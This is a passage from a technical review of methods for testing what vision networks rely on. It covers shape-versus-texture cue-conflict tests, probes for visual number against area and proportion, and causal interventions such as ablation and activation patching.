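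The conflict images also did not separate the cues cleanly. A texture made from many bottles contains bottle outlines, and Burgert and colleagues note that the transferred textures carry colour too. Kim and colleagues compared how well models recognised each category in the conflict images and in pictures of shape alone. Success with the supposed shape cue correlated with success on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, and success with the supposed texture cue was also related to success on shape. An answer counted as texture-based may therefore depend partly on shape.

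### What the score leaves out

In the table above, the network gives far fewer shape answers in the last row than in the row before it, but its shape bias rises slightly because texture answers fall by an even larger proportion. Kim and colleagues illustrate the general point with two imaginary models that both have a shape bias of 80%. One gives the shape answer for 8% of images and the texture answer for 2%, while the other gives them for 80% and 20%.

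They also found real cases. Storing a network's numbers at lower precision makes it smaller but damages it. As they reduced the precision of ResNets from 32 bits to 2, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell while the shape bias rose. On their own test, which scores each cue separately, the networks became worse at using both shape and texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that using language during training shifts classifiers from texture towards shape on a similar conflict set, but that shift could come from better use of shape or worse use of texture.

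Limiting the permitted answers also distorts the result. Suppose a classifier ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, and rabbits are not among the test's categories. The usual scoring counts the answer as "cat". With all of ImageNet's classes available, CNNs on average classified 4% of conflict images by shape and 21% by texture, a shape bias of 16%. With restricted answers, the figures were 20% and 30%, a shape bias of 40%. The restriction therefore made the CNNs look less dependent on texture than they were on these images, though other flaws in a conflict test may bias the result in the other direction.

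### Preference and reliance

Even a perfect conflict test would show only which cue a classifier follows when the two disagree. In ordinary photographs they agree, and the classifier might depend heavily on a cue that it usually doesn't follow in a conflict. Burgert and colleagues measured this dependence, or *reliance*, by weakening one cue at a time and recording how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces, with a 3 × 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written names instead of icons.

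| Share of original accuracy kept | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that the conflict test made this look like texture bias. The improvement with modern training suggests that the weakness does not come from the architecture alone. In further experiments, classifiers of medical images relied more on colour, and classifiers of aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

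The comparison between columns assumes that the edits were equally severe, but the study's own checks give reason to doubt this. By its measures, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. These percentages are hard to compare, though, because moving a whole picture by five pixels also lowers the shape score sharply without making the object harder to recognise.

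Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, put the edits on a common scale. They described every picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, independent of the networks under test, and calculated how well these separate the categories:

*J* = (spread between categories)/(spread within categories)

The damage from an edit is then 1 − *J*(edited)/*J*(original). If an edit reduces *J* from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. The researchers blurred images to weaken texture and warped them with a grid to distort shape, using many strengths of each edit. At equal damage, all five of their CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape.

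This reversal comes partly from the edits, which Jiang and colleagues changed along with the scale. Before they matched the edits, ResNet-50 already kept less accuracy under blur (64%) than under warping (72%) at one representative setting of each, and so did three of the other four CNNs. Blur also removes some shape along with texture. In the checks by Burgert and colleagues, Gaussian blur left 66% of the shape, while the edge-preserving filter left 80%. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the edits, models and measurements they used. Their study makes a strong case against comparing unmatched edits, but it does not establish that CNNs in general rely more on texture than on shape.

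### A defence with squares and circles

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) defends the original claim and blames much of the disagreement on flawed stimuli. Kayyam used minimal stimuli, training small networks to distinguish striped squares from dotted circles at random sizes and positions in 28 × 28 pixel images. Either shape or texture was enough to solve the task. The test images then swapped the textures, removed the shape or removed the texture.

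The networks were almost perfect when the cues agreed, but they followed texture when the cues conflicted, even though shape had been just as reliable in training. They also did better on texture alone than on shape alone, so in this setting the conflict test and the removal test give the same result. This is good evidence that networks can favour texture even without the influence of backgrounds or style-transfer artefacts.

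The experiment gives less support to Kayyam's larger claim, that texture bias is built into convolutional architectures and that more data will not remove it. A plain multilayer perceptron, which has no convolution, did better with texture alone than with shape alone too, so convolution cannot be the only cause. Pixel area also remains a possible explanation, because stripes fill a whole square while its outline takes up only a few pixels, and the texture-only images were textured from edge to edge. Replications on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing make the result less likely to be a peculiarity of squares and circles, but all of these images are far simpler than photographs.

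Kayyam also tested a sparse CNN, which keeps only some of its activations. It used shape more in the conflict images, but the improvement did not carry over to the digits and clothing.

### Local edges and the arrangement of parts

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "shape", which can mean local contours, such as the curve of an ear, or the arrangement of the parts. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, isolated the arrangement. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one order and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a list of local textures and contours can't distinguish them.

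Their *Configural Shape Score* is the proportion of pairs in which a model recognises both objects. With nine categories, guessing gives 1/81, or about 1%. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, and the best came close to human performance. ResNet-50 scored 17%. New edges appear where the pieces meet, so they also tested BagNets, CNNs that see only small patches at a time. BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, so it is unlikely that models can recognise the objects from those edges alone.

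High accuracy on photographs did not guarantee a high score on the anagrams. Two transformers of similar design had ImageNet accuracies of 76% and 75%, but the one trained on labelled photographs scored 24% on the anagrams and the one trained to match images with language scored 78%. A high shape bias did not guarantee a high score either. Training on stylised images, training on deliberately perturbed images and forcing activations to be sparse all raised the shape bias substantially, with little or no gain on the anagrams. A network can therefore give more shape answers in a cue conflict without becoming much better at detecting how an object's parts are arranged.

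The researchers also looked for the source of this ability inside one high-scoring transformer, DINOv2. Transformers use attention to exchange information between image patches. When the researchers blocked exchange beyond the nearest one or two patches, the score dropped sharply, especially when they blocked it in the middle layers. Blocking the short-range exchange instead had little effect. These results are stronger evidence than a preference score because they connect the behaviour to a particular part of the computation.

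### Does a higher shape bias make a network more robust?

Geirhos and colleagues also repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a ResNet-50 on these images. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. It was also more robust to most of the distortions in their own tests, such as added noise and changes in contrast, and they attributed this to its use of shape.

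Their results on a broader benchmark, with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, are more mixed. On its error scale, where lower is better, the ordinary network scored 76.7. The network trained only on stylised images scored 77.3, despite its much higher shape bias. Only a network trained on both ordinary and stylised images did clearly better, at 69.3. The stylised-only network was also worse on undamaged photographs, with 60% accuracy against the ordinary network's 76%, which would have raised its error on the damaged ones. These figures do not refute the link between shape and robustness, but the robustness may instead come from training on more varied images.

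Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two explanations in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*. They raised the shape bias without stylisation by training networks on edge drawings as well as photographs. On 400 conflict images, a network trained only on photographs gave 63 shape answers, one trained with stylised images gave 144 and one trained with edge drawings gave 155. Although the network trained with edge drawings had the highest shape bias, it did not become consistently more robust. When they compared more kinds of training images, stylised edge drawings produced the most shape answers, but blending ordinary photographs into those drawings produced the best robustness and a much lower shape bias.

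The extra robustness therefore seems to come from the varied styles, and the higher shape bias seems to be a by-product. Mummadi and colleagues also found that they could considerably raise an ordinary network's shape bias or robustness by adjusting only the parameters that rescale its internal features. The network apparently already had the useful features but gave them little weight.

This finding concerns shape bias as the conflict test measures it, and a better measure of shape perception might still predict robustness. Across the models Doshi and colleagues studied, resistance to noise correlated at 0.81 with the anagram score and at 0.62 with shape bias. But those models differ in training data and design, which could improve both shape perception and resistance to noise, so the correlation does not show that better shape perception causes robustness.

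### The same images with a question attached

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) gave the original conflict images to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-4V and several versions of LLaVA. With multiple-choice questions, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%. Many of the models used the same image-processing component, CLIP, which had a shape bias of about 60% on its own.

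Rewording the question moved the shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often the answer matched one of the cues. The bias therefore depends on both the model and the question. Instructions can also shift people's bias somewhat, but in a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people told to ignore the shape still had a shape bias of about 70%.

The models usually put nearly all their confidence in one answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the top two choices in only 17.7% of cases, so the losing cue was almost absent from the output. A different question could often bring that cue out, so the model's internal representation of the image still contained it. The shape bias also does not account for refusals, and GPT-4V declined to answer about 10% of the questions.

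### Which question each measure answers

Kim and colleagues intend their test, REFINED-BIAS, to replace the original, but it measures something different because its images don't put shape and texture in conflict. They selected ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. Each image shows either white contours on black or rearranged patches from inside an object. A model that ranks the correct category in position *r* among all ImageNet classes scores 1/*r* for that image, and its average score over the images for a cue is its sensitivity to that cue. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, so the cues are far clearer than before.

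An even score still depends on which categories the researchers picked, and no image forces a choice between shape and texture. Kim and colleagues also validated the test partly by checking that it gave the results they expected from different kinds of training. One expectation was that training on stylised images should increase the preference for shape, but a test of that assumption can't take it for granted.

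Researchers have put some version of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 through all of the main measures.

| Measure | Question it answers | Result for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape bias, original images | Which cue decides these conflicts? | Texture, in 78% of decisions |
| Shape bias, texture only on the object | Which cue decides when the background is blank? | Shape, in 66% of decisions |
| Suppression | How much accuracy survives a particular edit? | 80% with smoothed texture, 28% with a 6 × 6 shuffle |
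| Suppression at matched damage | Which loss hurts more when the edits remove similar amounts of category information? | Blur hurts more than warping |
| REFINED-BIAS | How well does the model recognise each cue by itself? | About equally well |
| Configural Shape Score | Can it recognise objects from the arrangement of their parts? | In 17% of pairs |

Most of these results are compatible. The original experiment showed that texture determines the network's answer in many conflict images, and Kayyam's experiment shows that this can happen without a textured background. The critics have shown that changing the test images can change the size, and even the direction, of the same network's preference. How much the network relies on each cue is still disputed, because the answer depends on how one weakens each cue. The evidence best supports a narrower conclusion, that an ordinary ImageNet-trained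 ResNet-50 makes good use of local detail, including local contours, and poor use of the overall arrangement of parts.

### A checklist for the stimuli

1. **Test each cue alone and again after mixing.** Geirhos and colleagues made sure that the CNNs could recognise every source picture, but people could name the texture in fewer than half of the finished images. Ask for both cues in the finished input, and set aside inputs in which either is unrecognisable to the people or models under comparison.
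2. **Match the strength of the cues.** Vary the area, contrast or size of each cue and report how the preference changes. If halving the size of the object reverses the result, a single percentage is misleading. The same applies to edits that suppress a cue, whose severity needs a common scale.
3. **Keep the full set of answers.** Let the model choose among all the outputs it normally has, and count "neither" as a result. If the comparison requires fewer options, report the scores both ways.
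4. **Report absolute scores beside the ratio.** Give the percentage of all inputs on which the answer follows each cue, with errors and refusals included. A rise in one cue's share then can't pass for an improvement when the other cue has merely become weaker.
5. **Check that the inputs are not too strange.** Run consistent inputs through the same editing process. The original set already contains 80 of them, the images whose shape and texture belong to the same category, which drop out of the shape-bias score. If a classifier can't recognise a cat repainted with cat fur, its answer to a cat with elephant skin may reveal more about its tolerance for repainted pictures than about its use of shape.

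## Reading the signal from activations: number of dots against area and proportion

The shape and texture tests mostly score a network's answers, so they can miss information that the network holds but does not act on. A probe can look for that information in the activations, but it may also pick up a correlate, as Klein's probes did. The problem is acute for visual number, the number of dots in a picture. If *N* dots each have area *a*, their total area is

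*A* = *Na*

so doubling the number must double the total area, halve the size of each dot, or change both. In the same way, more dots must either spread over a larger region or sit more densely. No set of pictures can hold all of these properties constant while the number changes.

Equalising the total area of the dots, a common precaution, still leaves their combined perimeter as a cue to number. For *N* circular dots of equal size with total area *A*, the combined perimeter is 2√(π*NA*), so doubling the number at a fixed total area lengthens the edges by 41%. Image networks detect edges in their earliest layers, so a feature that seems to encode number could be tracking edge length instead.

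A better design varies the properties independently and measures the influence of each. In *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019) varied number, size (dot area and total area together) and spacing (the extent of the array and the density of the dots). They asked 40 people and 144 small networks which of two pictures had more dots, then regressed the choices on the differences in all three properties. People answered 83% correctly and relied mainly on number, but 35 of the 40 showed a measurable bias from size or spacing.

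The networks first learned to model the pictures without labels, and a linear classifier then learned to compare numbers of dots from the networks' activations. The three regression coefficients define a direction, and a smaller angle between that direction and a property means the classifier's choices followed that property more closely. After one pass through the pictures, the choices followed total perimeter (11.7°) more closely than number (15.6°). After 200 passes, they followed number (4.5°) much more closely than perimeter (16.0°).

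In the best-performing network design after 200 passes, differences between hidden activation patterns matched differences in number and in total perimeter equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.33 for each. The number-based choices therefore came partly from the classifier, which the researchers had trained to judge number.

### Fitting a probe that has no reason to use area

*NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to read the number of dots from the layers of vision-language models. The probes could read the number from early layers of the part that processes the image. But every dot in their training pictures covered 2,500 pixels, so 4 dots always covered 10,000 pixels and 100 dots covered 250,000. A probe that read total area would have done just as well, and early layers should carry total area too.

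Another of their image sets could be used to check whether the probe learned total area. In that set, the total area stays at 250,000 pixels while the number runs from 1 to 100, so a probe that had learned total area would output "100" every time. The four stronger models' own answers averaged 79.1% on this set, against 77.8% on pictures with equal-sized objects. This suggests that the models do not depend on total area, but the probe needs to be tested separately.

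As in the full test outlined earlier, it is safer to train the probe on decorrelated pictures, freeze its weights, and then score it on conflict pictures. If the probe were refitted on the conflict pictures, where more dots cover less area, it could score perfectly by reading area with a negative sign.

A probe can also succeed by learning the task instead of reading what the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this using ELMo, an early language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can do this only by recognising the word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real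 task minus the accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe's high score on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any labelling. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point.

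*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it one fixed label, so the best solution is pure memorisation. A more serious limitation for cue conflicts is that a probe that reads total area would do well on number and badly on random labels, so it would look highly selective.

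The control can include the suspected correlate, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched in, and states from earlier positions work more often. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves any link between position and success but breaks the others. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, with an average lead in AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. For dots, the equivalent control would shuffle the number labels among pictures with the same total area. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn only the link between area and number, and the real probe would have to beat it.

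Another useful baseline is to run the same probe on an untrained network, whose weights are still random. Its activations also depend on the picture, and a layer with tens of thousands of units can preserve much of the picture's information. If the probe does equally well on the untrained network, training did not create the signal.

### Number neurons

The baseline matters because of a well-known finding by Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (*Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, 2019). They trained a convolutional network to classify photographs of objects, then showed it 336 pictures, each with 1 to 30 dots. In the standard set, the dots were all about the same size. One control set held total area and density constant. Another varied the shapes of the items and held constant their *convex hull*, the outline of a band stretched around them all.

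The researchers applied a two-way analysis of variance to each of the 37,632 units in the final layer before classification. This divides the variation in a unit's response into an effect of number, an effect of the picture set, and an interaction, where the effect of number differs between sets. They called a unit number-selective if the effect of number was significant (*p* < 0.01) and the other two were not. The interaction serves as a cue-conflict test because a unit whose response depended on total area would respond to number in the standard set but not in the equal-area set.

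By this criterion, 3,601 units (9.6%) were number-selective. Each responded most to a preferred number and less to numbers further from it, much like neurons in monkeys. A small second network, trained on the activity of these units, was 81% accurate at judging whether two pictures had the same number of dots, compared with 50% for guessing.

Researchers soon found similar units in untrained networks. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) found them in AlexNet after randomly shuffling the weights within each convolutional layer. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* takes such results to suggest that repeated filtering and pooling can even out differences in properties such as size. If so, the architecture provides a rough number signal before any learning.

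Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, reject the original claim altogether. Nasr and colleagues had used seven pictures for each combination of number and set. When Zhang and Wu used 20, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 to zero. With seven pictures, a network with random weights had more number-selective units (12.8%) than the trained one.

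The criterion is weak because it requires two effects *not* to be significant, which is easy to satisfy with a small sample. For example, going from 4 dots to 16 quadruples the total perimeter if dot size is fixed and doubles it if total area is fixed. The response of a unit that tracked perimeter would therefore vary with number in both sets, and seven pictures might not be enough to reveal the difference in slope.

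But most of the units probably disappeared because the extra pictures revealed some effect of the picture set, so their disappearance does not show that they ignored number. A real effect of number becomes easier to detect in a larger sample, and chance alone should produce a significant effect of number in only about 1% of units. Zhang and Wu's result is therefore evidence against units that respond to number alone, but number could still be readable from many units together.

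Even if units pass this test of number selectivity with a large sample, the network may still misjudge number when dot sizes vary more than they did in training. Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to name the number of dots, and about 60% of its units remained number-selective with 100 pictures per combination. The network's accuracy was 95.6% on pictures like those in its training, but fell to 64.2% when the variation in dot size increased by 50%.

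A network can also count without pure number units. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) took a network already trained on objects and trained it to name the number of dots from 1 to 9. It eventually reached 99.6% accuracy. In its top layer, only 2.9% of the units that had been number-selective before this training kept their preferred number, and removing those units did not hurt its performance. Most units in that layer responded to both number and the type of picture. Number can still be read from units with mixed responses. For example, if one unit responds to number plus area and another to number minus area, their sum depends only on number.

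### Setting number against proportion

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, therefore looked at whole patterns of activation. Their pictures contained 1 to 30 dots, and they varied both the total and the proportion that were white rather than black. The 18,000 pictures covered all 495 combinations of white and black counts, with separate sets that controlled dot size, total area and extent. They compared untrained versions of twelve networks with versions pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, with no instruction about number.

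The two versions of AlexNet did almost equally well on an ordinary comparison of number. A linear classifier that read 256 number-selective units picked the picture with more dots 84.5% of the time in the untrained network and 85.4% in the pretrained one.

Cho and colleagues took a harder task from research on children, who often confuse a larger proportion with a larger count. For example, if one picture has 6 white dots out of 12 and another has 8 out of 24, the first has the higher proportion but the second has more white dots. On conflict pairs like this, a linear classifier trained to pick the higher proportion scored 49.9% on activations from untrained AlexNet and 60.6% on activations from pretrained AlexNet.

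The readout scored 76.9% on pairs in which the white-dot count and the proportion agreed, where guessing would give about 50%. It apparently responded to both properties, and its score of 49.9% on conflict pairs came from their effects roughly cancelling, not from guessing. Pretraining raised the score on consistent pairs by only 2 points, to 78.9%, so most of the improvement came on conflict pairs. The remaining gap of 18 points between consistent and conflict pairs shows that the count still influenced the readout.

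Some of that influence may come from the classifier. Four-fifths of the test pairs were consistent, and if the training pairs had the same mix, the count would have helped the classifier predict the right answer during training. Training it on decorrelated pairs would show more clearly what can be read from the activations.

The table gives results for all twelve networks, with the untrained version first. These classifiers use the full activations, so AlexNet's scores for number are higher than those above. The next part explains the geometry measures in the last two columns.

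| Network | Which has more dots? | Which has the higher proportion, against the white-dot count? | Angle between number and proportion | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 93.2% → 95.8% | 49.9% → 60.6% | 5.8° → 31.6° | 0.282 → 0.083 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.8% → 96.2% | 49.9% → 82.4% | 0.4° → 24.9° | 0.694 → 0.109 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 78.8% → 95.4% | 40.6% → 86.2% | 1.3° → 25.8° | 0.524 → 0.137 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58.9% → 96.0% | 37.5% → 92.5% | 16.9° → 29.9° | 0.532 → 0.094 |
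| DenseNet121 | 97.4% → 96.8% | 55.0% → 78.8% | 2.4° → 11.7° | 0.534 → 0.181 |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.8% → 98.4% | 61.9% → 95.0% | 17.8° → 20.6° | 0.187 → 0.073 |
| Swin-T | 86.5% → 96.4% | 60.6% → 86.2% | 22.3° → 38.4° | 0.248 → 0.087 |
| DeiT III-L/16 | 73.8% → 97.6% | 50.0% → 90.0% | 0.5° → 21.0° | 0.261 → 0.135 |
| UniCL Swin-T | 84.2% → 96.9% | 58.8% → 61.3% | 18.1° → 18.8° | 0.245 → 0.146 |
| gMLP-S | 95.4% → 96.4% | 44.4% → 79.4% | 0.7° → 33.3° | 0.207 → 0.154 |
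| Vim-S | 64.6% → 95.5% | 48.8% → 76.9% | 9.8° → 26.2° | 0.631 → 0.123 |
| PoolFormer-S24 | 67.1% → 96.2% | 60.6% → 74.4% | 1.7° → 39.8° | 0.352 → 0.111 |

Pretraining improved every network on the conflict pairs. In AlexNet, DenseNet121, ViT-B/16 and gMLP-S, the ordinary comparison would have missed most of this effect. In EfficientNet-B0 and several others, pretraining also greatly improved the ordinary comparison, so the difference was visible without the conflict test. The AlexNet figures are averages over 20 networks and the ResNet-50 figures are averages over 5, but each of the others comes from a single network. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* also reports a difference between trained and untrained AlexNet for objects in realistic scenes, and suggests that the difference comes from learning to separate objects from their background.

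Cho and colleagues also tested number against area by fitting a readout on the original pictures and applying it unchanged to new ones. In the new pictures, total area rose with number, was balanced across numbers, or fell as number rose. The readout from pretrained AlexNet was more accurate than the one from untrained AlexNet in all three cases. The benefit of pretraining therefore probably does not come from a better reading of area, though the test does not measure how much the readout still relies on area.

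Scores on conflict pairs can mislead when taken alone. An AlexNet trained on images of random noise scored 72.5% on conflict pairs, compared with 60.6% for the pretrained network. But it scored only 52.3% on consistent pairs, and its readouts of number and proportion were no better than always giving the middle answer. Its readout was apparently biased against the white-dot count, like the signal in the earlier example that always favours the smaller-looking object.

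### Angle, overlap and cross-quantity ablation

To find the part of the activations that varies with number, Cho and colleagues averaged the activations over all pictures with the same number of dots. They then extracted the one or two directions along which the 30 averages differed most. These directions span the number subspace. They found the proportion subspace by applying the same procedure to proportion.

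The *principal angle* is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. If the columns of *V*ₙ and *V*ₚ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, then

cos θ = σₘₐₓ(*V*ₙᵀ*V*ₚ)

where σₘₐₓ is the largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. At 0° the subspaces share a direction, and at 90° they are perpendicular.

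To measure *representational overlap*, the researchers fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the activations for each combination of number and proportion, then averaged the overlap across all pairs of distributions. The overlap ranges from 0 for fully separate distributions to 1 for identical ones. For two distributions with the same spread whose centres are *d* standard deviations apart, it is exp(−*d*²/8), which gives 0.61 at two standard deviations and 0.14 at four.

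*Cross-quantity ablation* tests whether the readout of one quantity depends on the subspace of the other. The researchers fitted a decoder for number, held it fixed, removed all variation along the proportion subspace, and measured how much the decoder's error grew. They did the reverse for proportion. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same dimension.

A simple model shows why the angle matters for ablation but much less for accuracy. Suppose that each step in number moves the activations by a unit vector **u**, and each step in proportion by a unit vector **v**, at an angle θ to **u**:

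**x** = *N***u** + *P***v**

A linear decoder can cancel the effect of proportion by using only the component of **x** perpendicular to **v**. That component equals *N* sin θ, so dividing it by sin θ gives *N*. The decoder can therefore recover number at any angle above zero, although a small angle makes the signal weaker relative to the noise.

Ablation removes everything along **v**, including part of each step in number. Only a fraction sin θ of the step's length remains, which is 0.10 for untrained AlexNet and 0.52 for pretrained AlexNet. This would not affect a decoder that already ignored **v**, but a decoder fitted to noisy activations usually also uses the number signal along **v**, which is most of the signal when θ is small.

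Cho and colleagues tested this by editing the activations of the pretrained networks. They changed the angle by up to 15° either way while keeping the overlap nearly constant, and fitted new decoders after each change. A larger angle reduced the damage from ablation and hardly affected accuracy. They also kept the angle fixed and changed the overlap by shrinking or stretching the spread around each average. More overlap lowered accuracy and increased the damage from ablation.

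Accuracy stayed stable partly because of the design. Overlap limits how well any decoder can tell the combinations apart, so an edit that preserves the overlap can change accuracy only slightly. The experiment still shows that readouts from two sets of activations can be equally accurate but differ in how much they depend on the other quantity.

The effect of pretraining on this independence is less consistent. In AlexNet, removing the proportion subspace added 3.22 steps to the average error in number before pretraining and 1.97 after, but removing the number subspace did slightly more damage to proportion after pretraining than before. The comparison makes sense only for networks where both decoders beat a constant guess to begin with. Among these, pretraining reduced the damage to number in four of five networks, but the damage to proportion in only four of ten.

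The angle also predicts conflict scores poorly. Pretraining widened it by 2.8° in ViT-B/16, which gained 33 points on the conflict pairs, and by 38° in PoolFormer-S24, which gained 14. An AlexNet trained without labels on computer-generated patterns reached 58.3°, nearly twice the angle of the version trained on photographs, but its score on the conflict pairs, 59.6%, was about the same as that version's. Its large angle shows that the separation can arise without labels or natural photographs. Training on noise, or on photographs with shuffled labels, left the angle below 2°.

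### Readouts from outside the network

None of the twelve networks was trained to judge number or proportion. The researchers supplied every decoder, and the ablations changed the decoders' inputs. The results therefore show that number can be decoded, but not whether the networks use it. Testing whether they do requires intervening on a network that performs the task itself, such as a vision transformer trained to count.

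In *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain* (Kondapaneni and Perona, 2021), the number signal appears without a probe. The network saw a scene before and after an action and had to decide whether someone had added an object, removed one or shaken the scene. It never received number labels, and its training scenes held at most three objects. The network reduced each picture to two values, and when plotted, the pictures fell along a line in order of number. The order held up to 30 objects, even in a version whose objects varied in size and contrast. The researchers looked for other image properties that might explain the order and found no convincing candidate, though a set of conflict pictures would be a stronger test. The network's own classifier received the same two values but made more errors in recognising the action once scenes had more than three objects, so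 the order extended well beyond the range in which the network could use it well.

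## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the signal

To find out whether a network uses a number that a decoder can read from it, a researcher has to change the signal that encodes the number while the network performs its own task and see whether the network's answer changes.

### Four ways to change a signal

Let **h** be the activation vector at some layer, and let **v** be a direction of length one that supposedly encodes the number of dots. The product **h**·**v** is the reading along that direction. *Ablation* removes it:

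**h**′ = **h** − α(**h**·**v**)**v**

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component along **v**, and a smaller α removes part of it. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this formula to test whether models trained on both images and text draw on visual information when they solve problems in words. They ablated a direction that separates images from text in Chameleon-7B. Accuracy on a navigation task fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6 points, so the ablation had not simply damaged the model. If a property occupies several dimensions, the formula becomes **h**′ = **h** − α**BB**ᵀ**h**, where the columns of **B** are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

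Ablating the reading by setting it to zero tests whether the network needs it. If the answer stays the same, the network may not use the signal, or it may have a second copy elsewhere. If the answer changes, the cause may be the abnormal value rather than the loss of the signal. For example, if the reading is 11 for one dot and rises by 1 with each further dot, a reading of zero would correspond to minus ten dots. Setting the reading to its average is safer.

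*Addition*, or steering, gives **h**′ = **h** + β**v**. It allows a more specific prediction. In this example, setting β = 2 should change the answer from five to seven.

For *patching*, the researcher takes activations from a donor input and inserts them at the same place while the network processes a target input. This requires no theory of how the network encodes number, but it transfers everything else at that place too. *Subspace patching* transfers only the reading along **v**. If **t** and **d** are the activations for the target and the donor, the patched activations are

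**t**′ = **t** + (**d**·**v** − **t**·**v**)**v**

Researchers also call a patch an *interchange intervention*, especially when they score it against an explicit hypothesis. The hypothesis is a small causal model, such as "count the dots, then name the count". The researcher works out what this model would answer if its count came from the donor, then makes the corresponding patch in the network:

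interchange intervention accuracy = (patched runs that give the predicted answer)/(all patched runs)

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a score of 100% means the causal model faithfully describes the network under the patches tested. Lower scores need to be compared with a baseline. If pictures are paired at random and counts run from 1 to 10, donor and target have the same count in a tenth of pairs, so a patch that did nothing would score 10% in a network that counts perfectly. Leaving those pairs out lowers that score to 0%.

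### Setting the signal against the input

Patching creates a cue conflict inside the network. Suppose the picture shows five dots, and the researcher inserts activations from a picture with three.

| Answer after the patch | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Three | The network uses something in the patched activations that differs between the two pictures |
| Five | The network does not use these activations for the count at this layer, or it has another copy of the count |
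| Four | The patched activations contribute to the answer along with others |
| Some other number, or no number | The patch disrupted the network |

A network may become much less confident in "five" without changing its answer, so researchers often measure probabilities as well. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, a paper presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, define a causal influence score:

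CI = ½[(gain in probability of the predicted answer) + (loss in probability of the original answer)]

If a patch raises the probability of "three" from 0.02 to 0.80 and lowers that of "five" from 0.95 to 0.15, the score, which averages the two changes, is 0.79. But a patch that only lowers the probability of the original answer can score up to 0.5. In an experiment on Llama 3 in the supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, the score was 0.21 although the predicted answer had a probability of 0.00 after the patch. It is therefore better to report the two probabilities separately.

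### Networks that count objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count from 1 to 10 black squares and rectangles, until it made no errors on test images. The network keeps a vector, or *token*, for each patch of the image. Another token, CLS, collects information from the whole image, and the output layer computes the answer from it.

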